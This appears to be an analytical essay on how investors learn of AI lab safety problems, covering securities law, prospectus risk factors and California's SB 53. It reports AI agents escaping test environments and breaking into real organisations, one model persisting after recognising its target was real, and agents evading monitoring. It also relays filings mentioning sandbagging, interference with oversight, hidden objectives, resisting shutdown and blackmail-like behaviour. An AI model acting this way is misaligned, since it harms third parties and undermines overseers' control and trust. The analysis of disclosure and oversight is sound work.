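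A fund could also promise confidentiality, but it could not then trade until the news was public, so some funds may prefer not to ask. Amazon has commercial reasons to keep its shares and may not mind waiting months. Regulation FD therefore stops casual tips to favoured fund managers but leaves most of the information gap between cloud companies and funds.

The rule also applies only to material information. If Anthropic reasonably judges a safety incident too small to matter to its share price, it can tell one shareholder about it and not the rest. Shareholders who disagree cannot sue under Regulation FD, because only the SEC can enforce it.

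## When investors learned of past safety problems

An investor who learns of a safety problem only after buying shares has lost the best chance to ask for a lower price or a promise to fix it. The table lists six cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the order they happened. The last column covers share sales priced after the event but before the public knew the facts.

| Case | Happened | Lab knew | Public knew | Who revealed it | Shares priced in between |
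| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hacker reads OpenAI's internal messages | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | 4 July 2024 | The New York Times | Yes: employee share sale in February 2024 |
| OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman | 17 November 2023 | Same day | Same day; accounts of the reasons from March 2024 | The board, then a law firm's review and a former director | Yes: the February 2024 sale, before either account |
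| Claude breaks into three organisations | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Yes: $65 billion round announced on 28 May |
| Gemini breaks into three companies | May 2026 | Late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google | Yes: Alphabet's shares trade every working day |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 23 September | Australia's prime minister | No reported sale |
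| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July, after missed warnings | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No reported sale |

OpenAI's investors avoided the problem in 2026 partly because of timing. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's last big funding round closed in March, raising $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Both of the 2026 OpenAI break-ins in the table came after that.

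The six cases are not a fair sample. If a lab told its backers about a problem in confidence and then fixed it, outsiders would probably never hear of it, so any successes of private bargaining are likely to be missing. Problems that nobody has discovered are missing too. There are also many other public cases. Reuters counted more than 15 OpenAI-related incidents that came to light within two months, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. One was a break-in at RubyGems, which distributes Ruby software, in May, before the Hugging Face attack, as Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reported. Meta has also disclosed an incident, and Anthropic has reported a fourth.

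The key question is whether the lab knew about the problem when investors might have asked. In some cases it did not. In others it knew and did not tell them. In the rest, there is no public record of what investors heard in private. Some cases moved from one group to another as the lab learned more.

### When the lab did not know

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and four days later it submitted its draft prospectus to the SEC. Claude had been breaking into real organisations since April. Anthropic says it did not find out until late July, so by its account it could not have warned the investors.

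The evidence was already available in test transcripts, however. In one of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate test runs. Each time, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

An investor in the May round could have asked how many test transcripts anyone had read and whether anyone had checked that the test machines were offline. No published account of the round mentions either question, but the negotiations were private, so someone may have asked.

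The same buyers did know about another security problem. In April Anthropic said it was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had got into Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model with strong hacking skills, through a contractor's systems. Jungco (2026) covered the report in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* on 22 April, five weeks before the round. Public knowledge of the incident did not stop the deal, which valued Anthropic at more than two and a half times its February valuation of $380 billion. The company's revenue was growing very fast, which probably explains most of the rise, and nobody can say what the price would have been without the incident.

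Google also did not know about the Gemini break-ins until Irregular told it. An Irregular spokesperson said the firm had told all the affected labs in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anthropic had notified Irregular on 27 July, so Google may have learned of the break-ins because Anthropic had searched for its own incidents.

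### When staff saw warning signs

The Hugging Face case is harder to classify because some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) using an improvised message board, and other agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged activity that responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

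According to Fortune (2026), the agents first entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July and compromised part of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had come forward. OpenAI says it detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. It told the public on 21 July.

By June, people at the lab had seen evidence that its agents were escaping their limits, but they had not concluded that an attack on another company would follow. The company later wrote that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The people who saw those signals may also have had no reason to tell anyone who dealt with shareholders. If an investor had held a side letter requiring notice of any escape from a test environment, what the team saw in May would have triggered that requirement. Whether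 the notice went out would have depended on whether the engineers who saw agents on the internet knew about the letter.

OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the people drafting OpenAI's filing had heard about the alert, and there is no need to assume that they knew and left it out.

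Executives described the message board at a security conference in Las Vegas in early August. OpenAI did not publish the missed warnings until 26 August, when it also disclosed that its agents had broken into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Anyone considering buying OpenAI shares in the first week of August would have known about the attack but not about the alert, which is more useful for judging how carefully the company monitors its models.

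### When the lab knew and investors were not told

Google knew that Gemini had broken into three companies for about seven weeks, from late July to 18 September, before Alphabet's shareholders in general did. This delay is on the record because Google defended its decision not to disclose the break-ins. People bought and sold Alphabet shares throughout that period.

The break-ins were probably too small to be material to Alphabet, so Google may not have had to disclose them. But most of Alphabet's shareholders buy on the open market, where they have nobody to ask about such problems.

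The other clear case is the dismissal of Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. OpenAI's investors learned of it when the public did, from a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Even Microsoft's Satya Nadella could not get a meaningful explanation from the directors, according to his testimony.

By the employee share sale of February 2024, Altman was back in charge, but there was still no official account of why he had been fired. OpenAI published one on 8 March, a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and found that it did not result from concerns about product safety or about what OpenAI had told investors. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, said on a podcast that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

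These accounts conflict less than they seem to; a board can stop trusting a chief executive over how he reports on safety without believing that the products are unsafe. An investor would care about the difference, because if information about safety processes is wrong, other assurances are likely to be wrong too. The buyers in February had neither account, unless somebody gave them one privately.

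### When no record shows what investors heard

The New York Times reported on 4 July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees at a company meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided not to announce the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

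It is unknown whether they told investors. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and its engineers worked alongside OpenAI's, so it could easily have heard about the hack, formally or informally. In the February 2024 share sale, the sellers were employees, many of whom would have known about the hack from work. The buyers, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, may have asked about security breaches and received a full answer, or they may have first learned of this one from the newspaper five months later. A theft of research ideas might also have mattered more to them than most safety incidents, because those ideas are much of what a buyer of shares is paying for.

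More is known about the Medicare case, because Australian officials had to release their correspondence. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards and had been instructed to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It took public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours.

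The office of Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, learned of the breach nine days after the email. Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September and called OpenAI's delay in reporting it "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI now promises to immediately notify parties affected by a breach.

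It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's investors heard about the breach in August. The agent had found a way to make a government server carry out its instructions, and anyone who knew about the weakness could have tried the same thing until the agency fixed it. Briefing shareholders in August would have spread word of the weakness before the agency knew, which is a good reason not to have told them first. Officials in Canberra also worried in their messages that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. A sensible investor would ask to be told after the victim, and would accept that this sometimes means waiting.

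Reports of what labs tell investors privately are mostly about money. In October, two sources told Reuters that OpenAI was rushing to secure commitments before Anthropic listed. One of them said OpenAI had told investors that its yearly revenue had reached $50 billion and would hit $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. Investors may also have heard about safety in the same meetings without it being reported, since sources tend to tell financial reporters what they ask about.

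### Disputes among staff

Former employees have some of the most useful knowledge about a lab, and an investor checking a company would normally call a few of them. At OpenAI, those calls could have been misleading until May 2024. That month, Vox reported that departing employees faced an exit agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for many was most of their wealth.

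Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with similar terms, some of them signed by Altman and other executives. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from going to regulators.

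Because of the exit agreements, if few former employees complained before May 2024, an investor could not tell whether they were content or afraid of losing their shares. The buyers of February 2024 had this problem when they did their checks. Their lawyers may have seen the standard exit agreement, since buyers' lawyers often review employment documents, but there is no public evidence either way.

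After the 2023 hack, OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 and said that his security concerns were not the reason. Outsiders learned about the memo only after he had left.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that labs held much non-public information about the risks of their systems and had only weak duties to share it. They considered whistleblower laws insufficient because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked labs to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to stop retaliating against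 people who go public when other channels have failed. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, but did not include investors among the recipients.

Investors did not visibly punish OpenAI for these problems. In October 2024, after the letter and the exit agreements had become public, they put $6.6 billion into the company at a valuation of $157 billion.

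Anthropic's disputes have been more open, at least lately. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The company closed a $30 billion funding round the same month. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. The next day Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models act as their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said the risk from current models was low.

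Hubinger's 10% is necessarily a guess, but his remark about the plan is a statement about the company by a manager in a position to know, and a prospective shareholder could take it into account. The commentary site thought the timing put Anthropic in a difficult position. If Anthropic's prospectus described the danger as bluntly as Hubinger had, critics could quote it in court, and if it played the danger down, a current manager would be on record contradicting it.

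At that point the prospectus was still confidential. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), Anthropic amended its draft five times in private after June and published it on 26 October. The Los Angeles Times reported that the draft had circulated among investors and reached journalists by 30 September, so the best-connected buyers could read it almost four weeks before everyone else. The next section covers what they could read in it about the break-ins. Ordinary buyers were not behind on the staff dispute, because Coxon and Hubinger had posted publicly ten weeks before Anthropic's offer was priced in November.

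### What the record implies for bargaining

As far as the public record shows, none of these problems came to light because an investor asked. Some should have if large investors could get what they need by asking. The press revealed the 2023 hack and the Gemini break-ins, and a head of government revealed the Medicare breach. Most of the 2026 discoveries go back to Hugging Face noticing an intruder. After Hugging Face announced this, OpenAI made its own announcement, which led both Anthropic and OpenAI to search their records. OpenAI's search found the Medicare breach.

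Bargaining may still be enough, because a successful private briefing would leave no public record, but that view depends on briefings nobody has documented. Nadella made the best-documented attempt by an investor to find something out, and he failed despite having far more leverage than any venture fund.

Even a perfect right to be told would have shortened only the delay between a lab discovering a problem and disclosing it, not the delay before discovery. Anthropic was unaware of its first break-in for about three months, then took six days to disclose all three. OpenAI took eight weeks to find the Medicare breach, and the public learned of it six weeks later. Google's two delays were about equal, at seven weeks or more each.

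Investors could bargain for a lab to search harder for safety problems, which is the most promising option in the record for people who trust bargaining. Anthropic needed two days to find its three incidents. If investors in the May round had made their $65 billion conditional on a similar search, it would probably have turned up the earliest cases before they paid. The objection is that nobody outside the labs knew in May what to search for. Checking for test machines with a live internet connection became an obvious step only after the Hugging Face incident.

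Investors have also had little reason to insist so far. The November offer valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so those who bought in May without knowing about the break-ins hold shares worth much more than they paid. The incidents have mostly harmed the organisations whose systems the models entered, and none of those organisations took part in the share sales.

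## What a stock market listing makes public

No investor is publicly known to have uncovered a lab's safety problem by asking about it. A company that lists its shares, however, must disclose some information even if no one asks. US securities law sets out what its prospectus must contain and lets buyers claim compensation for serious errors.

### What a listed company has to tell

SEC rules require a prospectus to describe what makes the shares risky. Companies must group the risks that any business might face at the end of the risk section, and add a short summary if the section runs past 15 pages. They must also describe their business, their finances and any known trends likely to affect their results. None of these rules mentions AI models, so a lab has to report a failed safety test only if one of the general requirements covers it.

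SEC staff check that the drafts follow the rules and send comments, but they do not test the company's products. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy or adequacy.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement contains an untrue statement of material fact. They can also sue if it omits a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers do not have to show that the company knew about the error or omission, so an honest mistake, which would defeat a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5, is no defence for the company. Staying silent about safety is therefore riskier than it is in a private sale.

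Buyers can also sue the directors and the banks that sell the shares, who can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully. Twenty-two banks worked on Anthropic's offering, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs analyst. Each had a legal reason to ask about break-ins, test results and staff complaints before putting its name on the cover of the prospectus, but nobody outside the deal knows what they asked.

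Under Section 11, buyers can recover only losses below the offer price. Anthropic's offer price was $83, but the first trade was at $111.50. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their Anthropic holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal. Those shares mixed with the new ones immediately, so many people who bought on the open market will struggle to prove that theirs came from the offering.

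After the listing, the company has to keep reporting.

| Form | When the company files it | What it can reveal about safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S-1 | Before it sells shares | Risk factors, including past incidents if they are material |
| 10-K | Once a year | A full, updated set of risk factors |
| 10-Q | After each of the first three quarters | Material changes to the risk factors |
| 8-K | Within four business days of certain events | A new chief executive, a major contract, a material cyberattack on the company |

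Anthropic's amended prospectus covered the third quarter of 2026, so its first regular report will be its annual report for 2026, the 10-K, due by 31 March 2027. A newly discovered safety problem could go unreported until then unless it is one of the events that companies must report on Form 8-K.

The SEC disclosure item that seems most likely to cover a safety incident at a listed AI lab is the one on cybersecurity, added in 2023. It requires a company to report a material incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. But the item covers attacks on systems that the company owns or uses. If a lab's model breaks into another company's computers, that company may have to file a report, but the item does not obviously apply to the lab.

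### When a fact is material

Nearly all of these duties depend on materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, or, in other words, that it would significantly change the "total mix" of information available. The Court rejected a lower threshold because managers afraid of liability might then "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

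In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered when an event that may never happen is material to investors. Basic, a manufacturer, had denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was. Shareholders who had sold their shares after the denials sued. The Court held that merger talks can be material even before the companies agree on a deal. Its test considers both how probable the event is and how large it would be, and Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to apply the same test to AI.

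*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) is the closest of the three to a case about AI safety. Matrixx sold a cold remedy that brought in most of its revenue, and doctors had told the company that some users had lost their sense of smell. Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Court ruled unanimously that a small number of reports can be material, because investors and doctors act on evidence that falls short of statistical proof. On this reasoning, a lab could not dismiss a few break-ins merely because it had found them among 141,006 test runs.

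Anthropic has given investors a reason to think its test results can be material too. In the draft prospectus that Wang and Soni reviewed in September, it said that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. If so, a result bad enough to hold back a major model would threaten Anthropic's sales. The same result at Google would threaten a much smaller share of Alphabet's income.

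The test works less well for the worst outcomes, because shareholders can lose no more than the price of their shares. An accident that bankrupts a lab therefore has the same magnitude for them as one that kills millions of people.

### Warning of something that has already happened

A company can mislead investors with a true warning. If hackers have already stolen its data and the company warns that they might, investors will reasonably assume that no theft has occurred.

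Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid $350 million in 2024 to settle a shareholder lawsuit over an undisclosed software bug. Google staff found in 2018 that the bug, in the company's social network Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. The company fixed the bug without disclosing it, and Alphabet stated in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug that October, and a federal appeals court let the lawsuit go ahead in 2021.

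The Gemini break-ins followed a similar course, and the same newspaper exposed them. This time, though, Alphabet may not have had to make any statement about its risk factors during the seven weeks when it kept the break-ins to itself, because it usually files quarterly reports in late July and late October.

The same appeals court went further in 2023, in a case against Facebook. The company had warned in an annual report that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The court rejected Facebook's argument that the warning concerned harm to its business, which had not yet occurred. The Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it, so courts elsewhere in the country can still disagree.

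In October 2024 the SEC fined Unisys, a technology company, $4 million for describing cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions into its own systems. Two of the five commissioners dissented from that case and related ones, arguing that the agency was second-guessing companies that had been victims.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October 2026 is 335 pages long, and 93 of those pages cover risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words. The next longest in a group of technology listings had 50,400 words, and Meta's had 15,600.

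Anthropic disclosed actual incidents rather than hypothetical ones, reporting that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* gives the fullest account. Anthropic said the test machines were connected to the internet because of a partner's configuration error. The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said the affected parties had been notified, and that it had suspended certain evaluations and some higher-risk training environments.

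Little of this was new to anyone who had followed the company's earlier posts, but the prospectus made Anthropic liable for its accuracy. For example, the company wrote that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If the unpublished transcripts show otherwise, buyers in the offering may have a claim, which readers of a blog post do not. The statement does not cover Claude Opus 4.7 carrying on after it recognised that its target was a real company, because the model was still pursuing its assigned task.

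Anthropic also told investors that it may be unable to trust its own tests. In the September draft, it said that models may be aware they are being evaluated, and called this possibility "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that it might discover some of a model's abilities only after release, once they had caused a serious incident.

Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report goes into more detail, and anyone can read it without buying shares. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, according to the report, models may recognise tests more consistently than Anthropic's researchers believe, and the company's methods of measuring this are imperfect. A model that recognises a test could "sandbag", or deliberately perform badly, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to attract less monitoring. An investor reading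 a reassuring test result would want to know how hard the lab had looked for sandbagging.

The passages on safeguards contain the most useful admissions for judging Anthropic in particular. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's monitoring does not cover every internal and external deployment, and may miss subtle misbehaviour where it does. Anthropic also wrote that AI systems, including its own, had been involved in attempts to interfere with the mechanisms used to evaluate, grade or oversee models, and that systems assigned to assess other models had misbehaved too. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's statement that models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

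Claude is doing more of Anthropic's work. It wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and it increasingly carries out research, including safety research. Flaws in one model could therefore pass into its successors, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News quotes the company.

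Accounts differ on whether Anthropic presented blackmail as a past event or a future possibility. Mills reports a warning that AI models, including Anthropic's, have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the concern relates to advanced future systems and that Anthropic does not claim Claude behaves this way now. Both could be right if the filing discusses past tests in one passage and future models in another.

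The difference matters because Anthropic had reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer in 84% of runs of one test scenario. A warning only about future risks would come close to the fault in the Facebook case. But the result had been public for 17 months and was already part of the total mix of information, so a court would probably not find that investors had been misled.

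### Candid, but about what?

Mills called the prospectus unusually candid, but Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thought Anthropic was playing down the danger. He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Nolan's report supports part of this. She writes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, while the company acknowledges in the filing that such concerns exist, including "within our organization". That wording is easier to defend in court than a probability estimate.

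Mowshowitz also noticed that one of the dangers is Anthropic's own business plan. The company intends to use its models to build better models, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Elsewhere in the document, it warns that the same process could move faster than its ability to evaluate and safeguard what it builds. A shareholder who wants the company to avoid that risk is therefore asking it to give up this strategy.

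Anthropic also lists caution as a commercial risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Nolan recounts that in February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk.

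The September draft omitted Anthropic's safety spending, and press accounts of the public version do not report a figure either. Anthropic said that safety took 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July, which can be used to estimate a rough ceiling on safety computing. Compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. If all of that had gone to research and the sample week was typical, safety computing would have cost about $1.1 billion, or 3.4% of revenue. Most of the computing probably served customers, so the true figure is likely much lower. The estimate excludes salaries for safety staff.

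The financial pages also define Run-Rate Revenue, Anthropic's measure of its current rate of sales, to include money from customers who break its usage policy and are later cut off, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). If that amount were reported separately, investors would have a rough measure of how much misuse Anthropic catches and what catching it costs in lost sales.

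### How the drafts changed

The SEC publishes a company's confidential drafts once the company files publicly, so anyone can now compare the seven versions of Anthropic's prospectus up to and including the public filing. Anthropic amended the prospectus again on 2 November and set a price range on 10 November.

Lawyers who have compared the versions focused on control and money. The Legal 500 found that the founders' controlling share was absent from the first draft and that several boasts disappeared during the SEC's review, including a claim to the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history. Later versions added caveats to Run-Rate Revenue. The National Law Review found that a table of contractual obligations stayed blank in every version until 2 November. It also cautioned that some edits reflect new events or a change of mind by management rather than a comment from the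 SEC.

Neither comparison covers the safety text, but dates and quotations show some of its history. Anthropic submitted the first draft seven weeks before it discovered that its models had broken into other people's systems, so it must have added the passage on those incidents in a later version. Any general warning about unauthorised access in the June draft would have been an honest hypothetical, but by August it would have been misleading without mentioning the incidents.

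The most alarming language was in place by September. Wang and Soni quoted "self-preserving behaviors", attempts to "resist shutdown" and conduct "resembling blackmail" from the September draft, and reporters found the same phrases in the public filing a month later. The SEC's staff evidently did not make Anthropic remove them. The risk section already took up roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the draft's main body.

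Any questions the SEC staff asked Anthropic about safety should become public soon. The SEC normally releases its comment letters no earlier than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which in Anthropic's case means mid-December. The Legal 500's list of deletions suggests that the staff pressed hard for evidence behind flattering claims about growth, and the letters will show whether they did the same for claims about safety.

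### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX owns xAI, so its June prospectus also offered investors a stake in a lab that trains advanced models. Risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in the prospectus's main body, or 14%, by Wang and Soni's count. The equivalent share in Anthropic's September draft was 31%. Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to include such extreme existential warnings, which implies that SpaceX did not, although Elon Musk has said for years that AI could destroy humanity.

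The difference in length is poor evidence of which lab is safer. SpaceX may have judged that xAI's dangers mattered less to a company with other large businesses. Anthropic may have written more because it knows more, because it is more exposed, or because its lawyers wanted protection. An investor who marked Anthropic down for the longer list could be punishing it for being open.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Anthropic's drafts stayed confidential for almost five months. If OpenAI lists at the end of the first half of 2027, the latest date it now expects, the draft it filed in June 2026 could be nearly a year old before the public reads it. If it abandons the listing, its drafts may never become public. Some large institutional investors may learn more before the public does, because an SEC rule adopted in 2019 lets companies gauge their interest before filing publicly.

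OpenAI can stay private at a valuation above $1 trillion because US public reporting requirements don't depend on a company's valuation. A private company generally has to start reporting to the public when it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or expert investors. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count toward these shareholder limits, and a special purpose vehicle with hundreds of members generally counts as one holder.

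### New rules, and the case against them

Strauss and colleagues, who want mandatory disclosure, reviewed more than 7,800 company filings and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive about AI. They take this as evidence that companies under general rules promote AI more readily than they disclose useful information about its risks. But this is weaker evidence about labs, because most companies that mention AI in their filings use it rather than build it. A retailer with a new chatbot may have few risks to report, whereas Anthropic, under the same general rules, described its risks over 93 pages.

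A proposed AI incident rule would add an item to Form 8-K for material incidents. If it covered harm that a company's AI does to others, it would fill the gap in the cybersecurity item. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins four business days after finding them, so it would have met the deadline that applies to cyberattacks. A standing section of the annual report would describe how a company governs AI, much as companies have had to describe their handling of cybersecurity since 2023. Investors could then read the same headings for every listed company each year. Another proposal, to end the exemptions for very large private companies, would put OpenAI under the same rules.

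The SEC is moving toward requiring less disclosure. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance asking companies to define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it and report its material effects. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, argued in response that the existing rules already cover anything material and that the agency should not write a new requirement for each new technology. In January 2026 he opened a review of the rules on non-financial disclosure, aiming to cut detail that investors do not need. He also supports letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, so investors would wait longer for updated risk factors.

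The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acts against companies that exaggerate. In 2024 it fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. It could easily bring a similar case against a lab that claimed to have run safety tests it hadn't, but would find it much harder to act against one that ran the tests, got a bad result and made no claims about it.

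Atkins has a point about the volume of risk disclosure. Lawyers add warnings because a buyer who was warned has a weaker legal claim, and they have little reason to remove any. CBS News quotes Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Mowshowitz complains that S-1s are mostly repetitive boilerplate that no one will read, but adds that the important parts still matter.

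The more serious problem is that a careless lab could copy most of Anthropic's warnings word for word. Any lab can truthfully write that its models might cause harm, so the statement does not help an investor choose between labs. A rival could not truthfully copy the sentence about four models and a stolen password unless it had had the same accident. It also could not truthfully copy the admission about gaps in monitoring unless its own monitoring had gaps, and a lab with worse gaps might not know about them. A new form would help investors to the extent that it collected facts of this kind, such as the number of test transcripts staff reviewed or the share of deployments they monitor.

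When most of a document stays the same from year to year, the changes stand out. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found in *Lazy Prices* (2020) that companies that changed the wording of their regular reports tended to have worse share returns afterwards, that changes to risk factors were especially informative, and that most investors were slow to notice. Anthropic's first annual report will let investors make this kind of comparison for an AI lab. If the sentence about incomplete monitoring is gone by March, they can ask whether the company closed the gap in its monitoring or only changed the wording.

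## What AI transparency laws give an investor

Securities law requires a listed lab to disclose what matters to its shareholders. Since 1 January 2026, California has also required the largest labs to publish safety information for the public. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Anyone can read what a lab publishes under these transparency laws, including a shareholder too small to have information rights and a shareholder in a lab that has never filed a prospectus.

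### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text is in *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A new lab could therefore raise billions of dollars, train a model above the computing threshold and have to publish only a basic report, with facts such as which languages the model supports, which would give its investors very little information.

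A company above the revenue limit must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside testers, responds to incidents and manages the models that only its own staff use. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a reason. Investors could easily miss such changes before. *Silent Revision* (2026) tries to measure how labs alter their frameworks without saying so.

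When the company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put these in the system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks that many labs already published with each release. The company does not have to publish a report on models it keeps internal. Instead, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of their risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

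Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) say in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that labs have little guidance on what to write in these summaries. They recommend covering what the model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards apply and who is responsible. SB 53 has no such list for the summaries, so two labs could comply with summaries that have almost nothing in common.

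Labs must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If lives are in imminent danger, the lab must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. California's public records law does not apply to the incident reports or the internal-use summaries. Legislators may see redacted incident reports (CalMatters, 2025).

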